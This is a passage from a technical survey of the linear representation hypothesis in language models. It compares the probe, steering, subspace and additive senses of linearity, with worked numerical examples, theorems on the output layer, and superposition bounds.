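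The first experiment produced a single direction v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steered the model for the first task alone, adding α₂v for the second alone, and so on. Making the vector longer therefore changed which task it steered for, whereas the intervention sense requires a longer vector to produce more of the same effect.

The second experiment produced two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that each steered for a different task. Their sum steered for a third task, unrelated to the other two. Under the intervention sense, the sum should have steered for both original tasks.

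Ordinary neurons can produce such results. Suppose three neurons receive the strength c and output c − 1, c − 2 and c − 3, replacing negative results with zero. If a later layer adds the first output, subtracts twice the second and adds the third, the total is 1 at c = 2 and zero whenever c is below 1 or above 3. Another three neurons, with thresholds at 4, 5 and 6, respond only around c = 5. One direction can thus trigger different behaviour at different strengths. For the second experiment, let v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and be at right angles. A neuron that computes v₁·h + v₂·h − 1, and replaces negative results with zero, outputs 0 for either vector alone and 1 for their sum. A neuron that computes v₁·h − v₂·h outputs 1 for v₁ alone and 0 for the sum.

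Such neurons show only that a transformer *can* behave like this, and the trained vectors may work differently. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but objects to relying on linearity for any feature, particularly in safety work, where Hewitt recommends expecting complicated effects from every intervention and testing for them.

### Whether the model uses the vector itself

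The obvious objection is that gradient descent can search thousands of dimensions for a vector with strange effects, and the model may never produce anything like that vector when processing ordinary text. In that case, the experiments would reveal little about how the model stores concepts. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is equivalent to changing that layer's constant term, so learning the vector amounts to fine-tuning very few parameters. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes steering as an "extremely parameter-efficient form of adaptation".

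Hewitt replies that a difference of means or a vector from a sparse autoencoder is no more natural than a learned steering vector. An average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, Hewitt argues, and learned vectors steer better while preserving text quality. Hewitt invites anyone who thinks the distinction is critical to define "natural" formally, defend the definition and show that it excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt concedes that such a definition may well exist.

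The point about quality is a good reason to use learned vectors for control, but it doesn't help to identify the model's own concepts. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, give an example where the two come apart. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its weights to stop it from repeating itself. Wang and colleagues show that this edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction, by an amount that depends linearly on the current activation:

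(W + vuᵀ)a = Wa + (u·a)v,

where W is the original weight matrix, a is its input and u determines the amount. Astra had built the direction from short synthetic texts, with and without repetition. This worked substantially better than building it from the small model's own attempts at problems, even though those attempts are closer to what the model normally does.

Different vectors can also produce the same behaviour. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, a forum post from 2024, reports more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each make a model write code, so they can't all be *the* direction for code. In Hewitt's first experiment, by contrast, one direction would have to represent four tasks. Together, these results show that adding v can produce a behaviour even if v isn't the model's representation of it.

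These results count less against the additive sense. Olah's condition that a feature's intensity scales its vector applies to the vectors that features contribute when they are present, and a vector that steers for four tasks may not be one of those. A successful intervention does show that the later layers, with their weights unchanged, respond to the vector in the observed way. Those layers can respond usefully even to an activation that the model fails to produce itself. Cheng and colleagues found that swapping in a rotated activation from another model recovered 18% of the facts that a model stores but fails to recall.

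A difference of means still has one advantage as evidence over a learned vector, which succeeds on its training task by design. Nobody chose the difference of means for its effect on the output, so adding it could have failed to produce the predicted change. But Tan and colleagues show that the average can also include accidental features of the prompts, which limits this advantage.

A stronger definition of "natural" would require the model itself to add the vector to its activations. Neurons' output vectors meet this requirement by construction, and Shone and Dunlap found that they steer about as well as trained methods. The definition would also have to limit the vector's strength, because a neuron may never write its vector as strongly as a researcher adds it. Researchers could apply the same test to Hewitt's direction by measuring how far activations extend along it when the model performs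 each of the four tasks without steering. If the activations cluster around the four strengths Hewitt found, the model itself uses one direction for four purposes, and the objection fails. If they never come near those strengths, the direction reflects how the later layers respond to unusual inputs.

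## Where the subspace, probe and steering senses provably coincide

Hewitt's counterexamples rely on the layers after the steered activation, which can respond to a vector in complicated ways. After the last layer, the model only computes inner products and applies the softmax. Park and colleagues proved that three of the four senses are connected at this point in the network. Pairs of words with parallel offsets give a probe vector, and pairs of contexts with parallel offsets give a steering vector. Under further assumptions, a linear map converts one vector into the other.

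### Concepts as pairs of words

By the softmax formula, the log-odds of one possible next token y₁ against another, y₀, are

log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₀ | x) = λ(x)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)),

where λ(x) is again the context embedding and γ(y) is a token's unembedding vector. The results on probes and steering both follow from this equation in a few lines.

Park and colleagues treat a concept W as a hidden variable that depends on the context and influences the next word. W has two values in a fixed order, so male⇒female is the reverse of female⇒male. They assume that the next word determines the value of W, so "king" always means male. Counterfactual pairs such as ("king", "queen") and ("man", "woman") then specify the concept.

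Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, which means all four combinations of their values exist. For example, English⇒French and male⇒female are separable because we have "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, because a word can't be French and Russian at once.

### From parallel words to a probe

A vector γ̄ is the unembedding representation of W if every counterfactual pair (y₀, y₁) satisfies

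γ(y₁) − γ(y₀) = αγ̄, with α > 0.

The number α may differ from pair to pair, so the offsets must point the same way but can have different lengths. This is the subspace sense, applied to the model's output vocabulary. Substituting it into the equation for log-odds gives

log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₀ | x) = α λ(x)·γ̄.

The log-odds of the concept are therefore a linear function of the context embedding, and γ̄ works as a probe vector for every pair. Suppose the unembedding vectors are two-dimensional, and "queen" minus "king" and "reine" minus "roi" are both (0, 2). In a context with λ(x) = (0.5, −1), the log-odds of the female word are −2 in both languages. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the probability of "queen" is about 12%. The probability of "reine" is the same if the next word is either "roi" or "reine".

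This probe measures what the model is about to write, which may differ from what is true of the text so far. Park and colleagues point out that it also differs from a trained probe. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French could learn that correlation, but a direction computed from word pairs would not.

Marconato and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the log-odds for two pairs of words are proportional in every context, their offsets must be parallel, at least in the part of the space that affects the output. The subspace sense is therefore very demanding. For example, after "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the", a model should strongly prefer "king" to "queen". If the offsets were exactly parallel, it would also have to prefer "man" to "woman" there, with the two log-odds in the same proportion as in every other context. There is no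 obvious reason for a real model to do that, so we should expect real offsets to be only roughly parallel.

### From contexts to a steering vector

For steering, Park and colleagues use pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second context must make female words more likely but leave the odds for every separable concept, such as French against English, unchanged. A vector λ̄ is the embedding representation of W, the male-to-female concept, if the second context's embedding minus the first's is a positive multiple of λ̄ for every such pair.

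By the equation for log-odds, these conditions on probabilities are conditions on inner products. If γ̄ is the word direction for W and γ̄′ is the word direction for any concept separable from it, then

λ̄·γ̄ > 0 and λ̄·γ̄′ = 0.

Adding cλ̄ to any context embedding raises the log-odds for W by αc(λ̄·γ̄), which is linear in c with the same slope for every context. The log-odds for the other concept stay the same, because their change is a multiple of λ̄·γ̄′, which is zero. So λ̄ meets both conditions of the intervention sense exactly.

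The probe vector γ̄ may not meet these conditions. Suppose the slanted sheet shows unembedding vectors, so that the offset for French is (3, 0) and the offset for female is (2, 2). Adding (3, 0) to a context embedding raises the log-odds for French by 9, but also raises those for female by 6. A steering vector for French has to be at right angles to (2, 2). One example is (1, −1), which raises the log-odds for French by 3 and leaves those for female unchanged. The vectors (3, 0) and (1, −1) have swapped roles since the earlier example because we are now steering contexts instead of words.

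Park and colleagues map one vector to the other using a causal inner product, which they define as one that makes separable concepts orthogonal. They estimate this map as λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the vocabulary's unembedding vectors.

### Tests on LLaMA-2

They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096-dimensional representations. Of their 27 concepts, 22 came from the BATS analogy collection, four were pairs of languages, and one went from common words to rarer synonyms, such as "bad" to "terrible". Each concept had 4 to 63 word pairs.

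To check whether the offsets were parallel, they left out one pair at a time, averaged the offsets of the remaining pairs, and projected the left-out offset onto this average. For comparison, they also projected the offsets of 100,000 random word pairs. The real pairs lined up with their concept's direction much better than the random pairs for every concept except thing⇒part, as in "bus" and "seats". A thing has many parts, so perhaps these pairs don't all differ in the same way.

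Offsets can be better aligned than random pairs and still be far from the exact parallelism that the proof assumes. If an offset is αγ̄ + ε, where ε is the part not along the shared direction γ̄, the log-odds are αλ(x)·γ̄ + λ(x)·ε. An offset at 60 degrees to γ̄ would look extremely well aligned next to random pairs, but its ε would be 1.7 times as long as the part along γ̄. How much ε changes the log-odds depends on the contexts, so the probe needs to be tested separately.

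Park and colleagues ran such a test for French⇒Spanish. They computed the direction from 35 pairs of words, such as "année" and "año", and took its inner product with the embeddings of 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia. As predicted, the values tended to be negative for French and positive for Spanish. The male⇒female direction did not separate the two languages. This is better evidence than a probe's success usually is, because they did not fit the direction to the labelled contexts, so overfitting to those contexts can't explain the result.

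The steering experiment used 15 contexts in which the model's top prediction was "king", such as "Long live the". Adding the male⇒female steering vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" but not those of "King" against "king". The capitalisation vector did the opposite. As predicted, the French⇒Spanish vector changed neither. With the male⇒female vector, the top prediction after "Long live the" became "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and "queen" at 0.2. At 0.4, the top five were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women".

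At the last layer, any vector would have produced straight lines with equal slopes, so the agreement across contexts is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that a vector computed from word pairs changed the intended odds and left the others nearly unchanged.

A single-token method also can't distinguish a word from a longer word that starts with the same token. In one context, "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top token at a strength of 0.2 was "her", which makes little sense as a pronoun but could be the beginning of "hereditary". The token has the same unembedding vector in both uses, so steering towards female words makes both more likely.

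### What the theorems assume

The concepts must be binary, and each word in a pair must be a single token. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector and Park and colleagues had to leave it out. The French word "est" is also the first token of "estuary", which adds noise that they could not remove.

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that many concepts have no such pairs. For example, no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. They add that a pair can stand for several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in sex, first letter and playing-card rank. Averaging over many pairs helps only if the other differences vary from pair to pair.

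Their alternative is a variant of the difference of means that scales each difference to a standard length before adding them up. It covers far more concepts, but it assumes that each concept is a direction and that the observed differences scatter around that direction, so it doesn't prove that the senses coincide for these concepts.

The map from word directions to steering vectors also assumes that enough separable concepts exist. For each concept in a d-dimensional space, there must be d − 1 others that are separable from it and whose word directions, together with its own, span the whole space. In LLaMA-2, that means 4,095 other concepts, but Park and colleagues measured 27 in total.

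Superposition limits exact steering here too. Each steering vector must be orthogonal to the word direction of every other separable concept but not to that of its own concept. At most d mutually separable concepts can meet this condition at once.

### Categories and hierarchies

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe et al., 2024) extends the theory to concepts that have no natural opposite, such as being an animal. It adds the condition that steering towards animals must not change the relative probability of concepts within that category, such as mammals and birds.

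If a vector with this property exists, then, with a suitable choice of origin, every animal word has the same inner product with it and every other word has an inner product of zero. The value must be the same for "cat" and "dog", because otherwise steering towards animals would change their relative odds. This shared value gives the vector a length, which makes subtraction meaningful. The vector for mammal⇒bird is the bird vector minus the mammal vector, and the vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a tetrahedron that represents the category. The theory also predicts that mammal⇒bird is at right angles to the animal vector.

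They don't expect a trained model to satisfy this exactly. In Gemma-2B, they tested 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector from some of its words and checked it on the rest. For nouns, the held-out words projected to values near 1 and random words to values near 0, as predicted. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words. LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results.

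The right angles are weaker evidence because, as Lee and colleagues note, even random directions are nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains the hierarchy differently. In both word2vec, an early set of word vectors, and large language models, the directions of greatest variance separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. The paper derives this pattern from how often words appear near one another, without assuming that concepts are exactly orthogonal.

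### Models with the same outputs

Park and colleagues' theorems are about one model at a time. Marconato and colleagues start from the map described earlier, λ(s followed by q) = Aλ(s) + a, where s is a text and q is a question. They assume no hidden concept variables, so their definitions apply to strings of random characters as well as to words like "king" and "queen".

Such a map supplies a probe vector for each answer and also implies a version of the subspace sense. Under a mild extra condition, some directions in the space of word vectors substitute for the question. For example, if q is "Is the text written in English?", the inner product of λ(s) with the vector for "English" minus the vector for "other language" can equal, apart from a constant, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" after the question.

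Steering requires more, because changing one answer must leave the others unchanged. Adding a vector v does this if the first question's matrix maps v to something nonzero in its answer subspace and the other questions' matrices map v to zero in theirs. Marconato and colleagues state a condition for this in terms of the union of the subspaces that the other answers depend on. Read literally, the condition is too weak. If the answers to three questions depend on three different lines in a plane, any vector in the plane that changes the first answer also changes at least one of the others. The condition works if we replace the union with its span, which includes all weighted sums of vectors from the subspaces.

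Now take two models that assign the same probability to every next token after every text. By the equation for log-odds, their inner products between context embeddings and word differences must be equal. Write the second model's vectors with a tilde, choose d word differences from the first model, and put them in the columns of a matrix G. Then

Gᵀλ(x) = G̃ᵀλ̃(x).

If the word differences span all d dimensions, we can choose G to be invertible, and λ(x) = Mλ̃(x) for a fixed matrix M. If the context embeddings also span the space, M is invertible. Marconato and colleagues call these two requirements together the diversity condition. When both models have d dimensions and one of them meets this condition, their context embeddings are the same up to an invertible linear map, which keeps parallel vectors parallel.

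Without the diversity condition, vectors that are parallel in one model need not be parallel in another model with the same outputs. Suppose a model has two dimensions and three tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coordinate of a context embedding adds the same amount to all three scores, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. Marconato and colleagues add a wave to this coordinate to make a second model with identical outputs. A simpler change also works. If four contexts are at (0, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 1), the step from the first to the second and the step from the third to the fourth are both (0, 1). Moving the second context to (1, 1) changes the first step to (1, 1), which is not parallel to (0, 1), but leaves every prediction the same.

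Such distortions don't affect the linear map for a question, provided that the part of λ(s) the map uses and the part of the later embedding that determines the answer both lie where they affect the model's outputs. Then, if one model has the map, so does every model with the same outputs, even one with a different number of dimensions. The probe and subspace properties that follow from the map also carry over. This requirement always holds under the diversity condition.

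Marconato and colleagues leave open why linear properties are common, rather than concluding that all good models must share them. Researchers often find parallel offsets by plotting the directions of greatest variance. Large distortions in the irrelevant directions would dominate such plots, so the distortions must be small in practice, although equal outputs alone don't guarantee this. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models may happen to meet the diversity condition, or that training favours tidier arrangements. Their theorem also requires models to have a shared vocabulary and exactly equal outputs, whereas the outputs of separately trained models are only approximately equal.

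### Why the proofs stop at the last layer

At a middle layer, the model still has to turn the activation h into a context embedding. If F stands for all the remaining layers, with any earlier activations they use held fixed, the log-odds are

F(h)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

This is linear in h only if F is linear along the relevant direction, so parallel offsets between words no longer provide a probe for h. Adding v to h changes the context embedding by F(h + v) − F(h), which can depend on the text and need not double when v doubles. The residual stream carries v straight to the end, but the later layers also respond to it. Even the residual stream after the last layer is not quite the context embedding, because most models rescale it before taking the final inner products.

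The result about equal outputs fails for a related reason. Suppose a middle layer stores "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" at their original coordinates. In a second model, we multiply each vertical coordinate by the horizontal one, and the next layer first undoes this by division. The outputs are identical, but the offset from "king" to "roi" is now (3, 3), while the offset from "queen" to "reine" is (3, 9). A real transformer layer might only approximate the division, but the theorem allows any way of computing λ(x), so it doesn't rule out such a model.

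Park and colleagues say they don't address intermediate layers, where most probing and steering takes place, and Lee and colleagues warn that these proofs don't justify claims about such layers. One of Nguyen and Leng's methods, for example, rescales activations from these layers with the covariance matrix of the token vectors. This may work well, but only experiments can show whether it does.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) takes an experimental approach, fitting a linear map from the activation for a specific concept at an earlier layer to the activation for its category at a later one. Unlike the word-pair method, this also works for names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category "baseball player".

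## When one sense holds without another

At a middle layer, the four senses can disagree. Made-up activation vectors with only one to three entries are enough to show this. Such examples don't establish that the senses disagree in language models, but researchers have recently looked for several of these disagreements in trained networks.

### Additive but not linearly readable

The three features from the interference example, spaced 120 degrees apart, satisfy the additive sense by construction. Their vectors are a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If only one is active, we can tell which.

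Reading off all three values is harder. The three vectors add up to zero, so for any probe vector w,

w·a₁ + w·a₂ + w·a₃ = 0.

A probe for the first feature would have to return 1, 0 and 0 for the three vectors, but its three readings must add up to 0. The closest it can get is 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. Adding a constant of 1/3 corrects all three readings, but the probe then returns 1/3 when no feature is active.

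A nonlinear rule works much better. It subtracts the smallest of the three inner products from each of them and multiplies the results by 2/3. If the first two features have intensity 1 and the third is inactive, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the rule turns them into 1, 1 and 0. It returns the exact intensities whenever at most two features are active and no intensity is negative. No linear function can do this, because which inner product is smallest depends on the activation.

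*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe can therefore be perfect on its training data but fail on new combinations of the same features. Suppose the training texts contain only the first two features. The probe vector (1, 0.58) then returns the exact intensity of the first feature for every training text. But when the first and third features are both fully present, it returns 0 instead of 1. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls superposition linear if a linear decoder can recover the features, and non-linear if only a nonlinear decoder can.

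### The cost of linear reading

Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions each kind of reading needs. They consider m features, with at most k active at once and intensities between −1 and 1. If the decoder can be nonlinear, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classic result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering signals from few measurements. Among the combinations of intensities that would produce the activation, the decoder returns the one with the smallest total absolute intensity.

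When k of m features are active, linear decoding with a fixed allowed error ε needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and on the order of k² log m are enough. For both linear and nonlinear decoding, the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with m, so the number of features can be exponential in the number of dimensions. But doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding and roughly quadruples it for linear decoding.

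The proof is about interference. If feature j has the representation vector aⱼ and feature i has the probe vector bᵢ, the reading for feature i is

bᵢ·h = Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ),

where zⱼ is the intensity of feature j. Every term other than the one for i itself is interference. For the upper bound, Garg and colleagues choose the representation vectors at random and use each one as its own probe vector. With on the order of (k/ε)² log m dimensions, the inner product of any two different vectors is smaller than ε/k. At most k features are active, so the total interference stays below ε.

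The proof of the lower bound uses the m × m matrix of all the numbers bᵢ·aⱼ. Its rank is at most d, because each entry is an inner product of vectors with d entries. A 2003 theorem by Alon says that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only very small numbers elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair whose interference exceeds ε/k. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that there are enough such pairs for at least one probe to get this much interference from 2k different features. At least k of these push the probe's reading in the same direction, so a text with exactly k of those features makes the error larger than ε.

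This limit still applies when a neuron uses a threshold. Garg and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order for binary features, where the probe only has to put the two cases on different sides of a threshold.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. Nonlinear recovery then needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical model has 4,096. These numbers are rough because the formulas leave out unknown constant factors. The theorem also doesn't cover this example, because with 100 active concepts and an allowed error of 0.5, it applies only when there are more than 20 million concepts.

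The k² scaling also comes from requiring a guarantee for every possible set of k features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes one set of active features, draws the feature vectors at random, and requires only that the readings be accurate with high probability. The interference terms then have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of k instead of with k, and on the order of k log m dimensions are enough. For a million features with 20 active, an error of 0.5, a 1% chance of failure and no noise, Vompa's formula gives about 3,100 dimensions. Garg and colleagues' random construction, which covers all sets of 20 at once, needs about 88,000.

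Linear probes could therefore work on nearly all texts and still fail on a few unusual combinations. But a trained model's feature vectors aren't random. Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, and calls the connection to language models speculative.

Nonlinear decoding also requires knowing the feature vectors. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial data, a search that used the true vectors recovered the features almost perfectly, even in new combinations. Sparse autoencoders failed on the new combinations, mainly because their learned vectors pointed in substantially wrong directions.

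### Readable but not additive

Let z₁ and z₂ be two features that are either 0 or 1, and let the activation be

h = (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂).

Suppose the activation is (0, 0, 0) when two features are both off, (1, 0, 0) when only the first is on, (0, 1, 0) when only the second is on, and (1, 1, 1) when both are on. The probe vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) read both features without error. But the activation is not a constant plus a vector for each feature, because then turning on both features would give (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0). Turning on the first feature does not add a constant offset either, since it adds (1, 0, 0) if the second is off and (1, 0, 1) if it is on.

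We could restore the additive sense by counting "both at once" as a third feature. This always works when there are as many features as dimensions, they can all be read exactly, and their probe vectors are linearly independent. The readings then determine the activation through an invertible linear map, so the activation must be a weighted sum. But if we can add a feature for every combination, the additive sense rules out very little, so it is testable only once someone has fixed the list of features. Garg and colleagues assume that activations are additive when they derive their bounds, and they leave open when linear reading is possible without that assumption.

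### Readable but unused

Suppose a feature z is either −1 or 1, and the activation is (10z + e, 0.01z), where e is noise that is equally likely to be −5 or 5. Later layers use only the first entry, although the second is a faint but perfect copy of the feature. Fitting a probe to minimise squared error gives the vector (0, 100), which recovers z exactly, but swapping the second entry between two texts doesn't change the output.

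Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, argue that this is what ordinary least-squares probes tend to do. If we describe activations by their principal components (uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them), the probe's weight on each component is

cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the component's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a component with almost no variance can get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance, even if that covariance is only sampling noise. In the example above, setting λ/n to 1 changes the probe from (0, 100) to about (0.08, 0.002), which points almost entirely along the entry that the model uses.

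They tested this on the birth years of 8,000 people in Llama-2-7B. They took the activation at one person's name, replaced its component along the probe's direction with another person's, and compared the birth decade the model predicted with the second person's. The mean squared error was 13.7 for the unpenalised probe, the same as with no intervention. It was 7.1 for a probe with a penalty chosen to make such swaps work, and 6.4 for a direction trained on the swaps themselves.

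The unpenalised probe explained 93% of the variation in birth years, but this was measured on the same people used to fit it. With 4,096 weights and 8,000 people, such a probe would explain about half the variation even in random numbers. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, however. In a small transformer trained on an artificial process, the probes were fitted to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise. The unpenalised probe predicted its target almost perfectly, yet its error on interventions was about 100 times larger than the penalised probe's.

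Whether a model uses what a probe reads can also be a matter of degree. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each feature's vector aligned with the probe, and then by how much a small change in the feature affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

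Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for influence on the answer flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On held-out statements, the first two groups were closer, at 12% and 9%. The first group also had an advantage, because its features were selected partly for their influence on the answer. So the model seems to also use the features that ranked high only for the probe, but less.

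### Steerable but never written

For the opposite case, imagine a model that stores a text's language at the first token but not at the last. A later layer computes the score for French by adding the value at the first token to the second entry of the last token's activation. That entry is 0 for every text. Adding (0, 1) to the last token's activation raises the score for French by 1 for every text, adding twice that vector raises it by 2, and no other concept changes. The intervention sense holds exactly, but no probe can read the language from the last token's activation, which doesn't change with the language and contains no vector for French.

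This could happen in a transformer because a layer applies the same weights at every position, so it may respond to information in places where the model never puts it. It might also explain Hewitt's strange steering vectors. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by definition, since in their formulation a model can use a linear representation of a concept only if a linear function can already read that concept from the activation.

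### Different vectors for reading and writing

As on the slanted sheet of graph paper, a feature can be additive, readable and steerable and still need different vectors for reading and writing. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". Let the representation vectors be

a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8).

The probe vector for "cat" must have an inner product of 1 with a_cat and 0 with a_happy, and the other way round for "happy". The only solutions are

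b_cat = (1, −0.75) and b_happy = (0, 1.25).

A text about a happy cat has the activation (1.6, 0.8), and both probes return 1. Adding a_cat raises the reading for "cat" by 1 and leaves the reading for "happy" unchanged. Adding b_cat instead raises "cat" by 1.56 and lowers "happy" by 0.94, to 0.06. Using a_happy as the probe for "happy" also causes errors, because its inner product with a_cat is 0.6, so a text about a cat that isn't happy would still get a "happy" reading of 0.6.

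A feature's representation and probe vectors can be much further apart. For example, suppose each feature starts with a unit vector orthogonal to those of the other features. Adding three times a common unit vector to all of them gives the representation vectors, and adding three times a different common unit vector gives the probe vectors. The two common vectors are orthogonal to each other and to all the original vectors. Every probe still reads its feature perfectly, but a feature's probe and representation vectors now have a cosine of only 0.1, while the representation vectors of any two features have a cosine of 0.9. Garg and colleagues proved that this can't happen if all the representation and probe vectors have lengths close to 1. Linear reading requires each probe vector to be nearly orthogonal to the *representation* vectors of the other features, but doesn't require those representation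 vectors to be orthogonal to each other.

If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, multiplying b_cat by the covariance matrix of the activations gives a multiple of a_cat. If happy texts are more often about cats, the result also contains some of a_happy, and so does a difference of means.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how much the distinction between probing and steering matters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They constructed a series of directions ranging from a probe that corrects for the covariance within each class to the plain difference of means. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best one for probing in 59 of 60 cases, which covered truthfulness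 and sentiment at ten layers per model.

For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe vector to an activation a "type mismatch". Their alternative for the output layer, dual steering, adds the probe vector to the average of all unembedding vectors, weighted by their tokens' probabilities. It then finds the context embedding whose probabilities would produce the new average. They prove that, among all context embeddings with the desired probe score, this one changes the model's next-token probabilities the least, as measured by KL divergence.

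For small steps, dual steering amounts to adding the probe vector multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, where each token is weighted by its current probability. Those probabilities differ between contexts, so the least disruptive steering vector also changes with the context. This conflicts with the intervention sense's requirement of one fixed vector.

### Changes of coordinates

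Yao and colleagues give exact rules for how a change of coordinates transforms probe and steering vectors. Suppose we replace every activation h with Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a constant vector, and adjust the rest of the model to compensate. A difference between two activations, such as a steering vector v, becomes Av, because t cancels. A probe vector w must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse of A, transposed, times w) for its readings to stay the same up to an added constant. For example, doubling the first entry of every activation doubles the first entry of a steering vector and halves the first entry of a probe vector.

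The change of coordinates (x, y) → (x − 0.75y, 1.25y) turns both a_cat and b_cat into (1, 0), and both a_happy and b_happy into (0, 1). So whether a feature's reading and writing vectors are equal depends on the coordinates.

Yao and colleagues proved that no rule can convert probe vectors into steering vectors consistently under every invertible change, except the useless rule that always gives zero. To prove this in two dimensions, let the probe vector be (1, 0), which reads the first entry. If we stretch the second entry, or add a multiple of the first entry to it, the probe vector stays the same, so the steering vector must stay the same too. But stretching changes the steering vector unless its second entry is zero, and adding changes it unless its first entry is zero, so both entries must be zero. A useful rule requires choosing an inner product, and it is then consistent only under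 changes that preserve that inner product.

They also sort common measurements by which changes leave them unaffected. The table gives the main examples, and each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| Change of coordinates, apart from a shift | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | The number of dimensions that activations span; whether one subspace contains another |
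| Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling | Angles and cosines between directions; nearest neighbours; the leading principal components |
| Rotation and reflection only | Lengths and distances; the size of an intervention; a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error |

An invertible linear transformation of the activations preserves constant offsets, linear readings and the intensities in a weighted sum, as long as the associated vectors are transformed accordingly. But it can change the cosines that researchers often cite as evidence for these properties.

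Some changes to a model's vectors can't be ruled out because they leave its output the same. In a simple attention layer, the inner product of a query vector and a key vector determines how much one position draws on another. If we double the first entry of every query and halve the first entry of every key, these inner products and the model's output stay the same, but the cosines between keys change. Those cosines therefore depend on how the model is parameterized rather than on what it computes.

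One objection is that this framework merely relabels assumptions researchers already make. Park and colleagues, for instance, had already stated their choice of inner product. Yao and colleagues reply that stating the choice makes disagreements more precise. For example, Golechha and colleagues had argued that the right angles between Park and colleagues' concepts could arise because the space is high-dimensional or has been rescaled. The dispute is then about which inner product would make orthogonality informative. This reply is fair but doesn't settle which inner product to use.

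Sadeghi and Becker provide better evidence that the distinction is substantive. They used neutral text to fit linear maps between models, then transferred directions from one model to another with those maps. Steering vectors and probe vectors need different transfer formulas, as Yao and colleagues' argument implies, and each kind transferred well only with its own formula.

Another objection is that researchers study one trained model with one set of weights, so the angles and lengths in it are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues agree, but say researchers should check whether such facts hold across training runs before drawing wider conclusions.

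### Which sense implies which

The subspace and additive senses are closely related. If an activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, changing one feature always moves the activation along that feature's vector. Conversely, if every feature is either on or off, and turning it on adds the same offset whatever the other features are, we can reach any activation by turning on its features one at a time, so the activation is a weighted sum.

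Neither sense guarantees that a probe can detect the feature. If "king" is at 0 on a line, "roi" and "queen" are both at 1, and "reine" is at 2, then the step from English to French is always 1, but no probe can distinguish "roi" from "queen".

A constant offset comes close to guaranteeing successful steering. If adding v to the activation for "king" gives exactly the activation for "roi", and later layers receive no other information about the text, they must produce the same output as for "roi". But in a transformer, later layers can usually draw on other positions too, where the text is still English. The argument also covers only adding v itself, so adding half of v or twice v could have unexpected effects. And if the model doesn't use the language information stored in this activation, adding v won't change the output.

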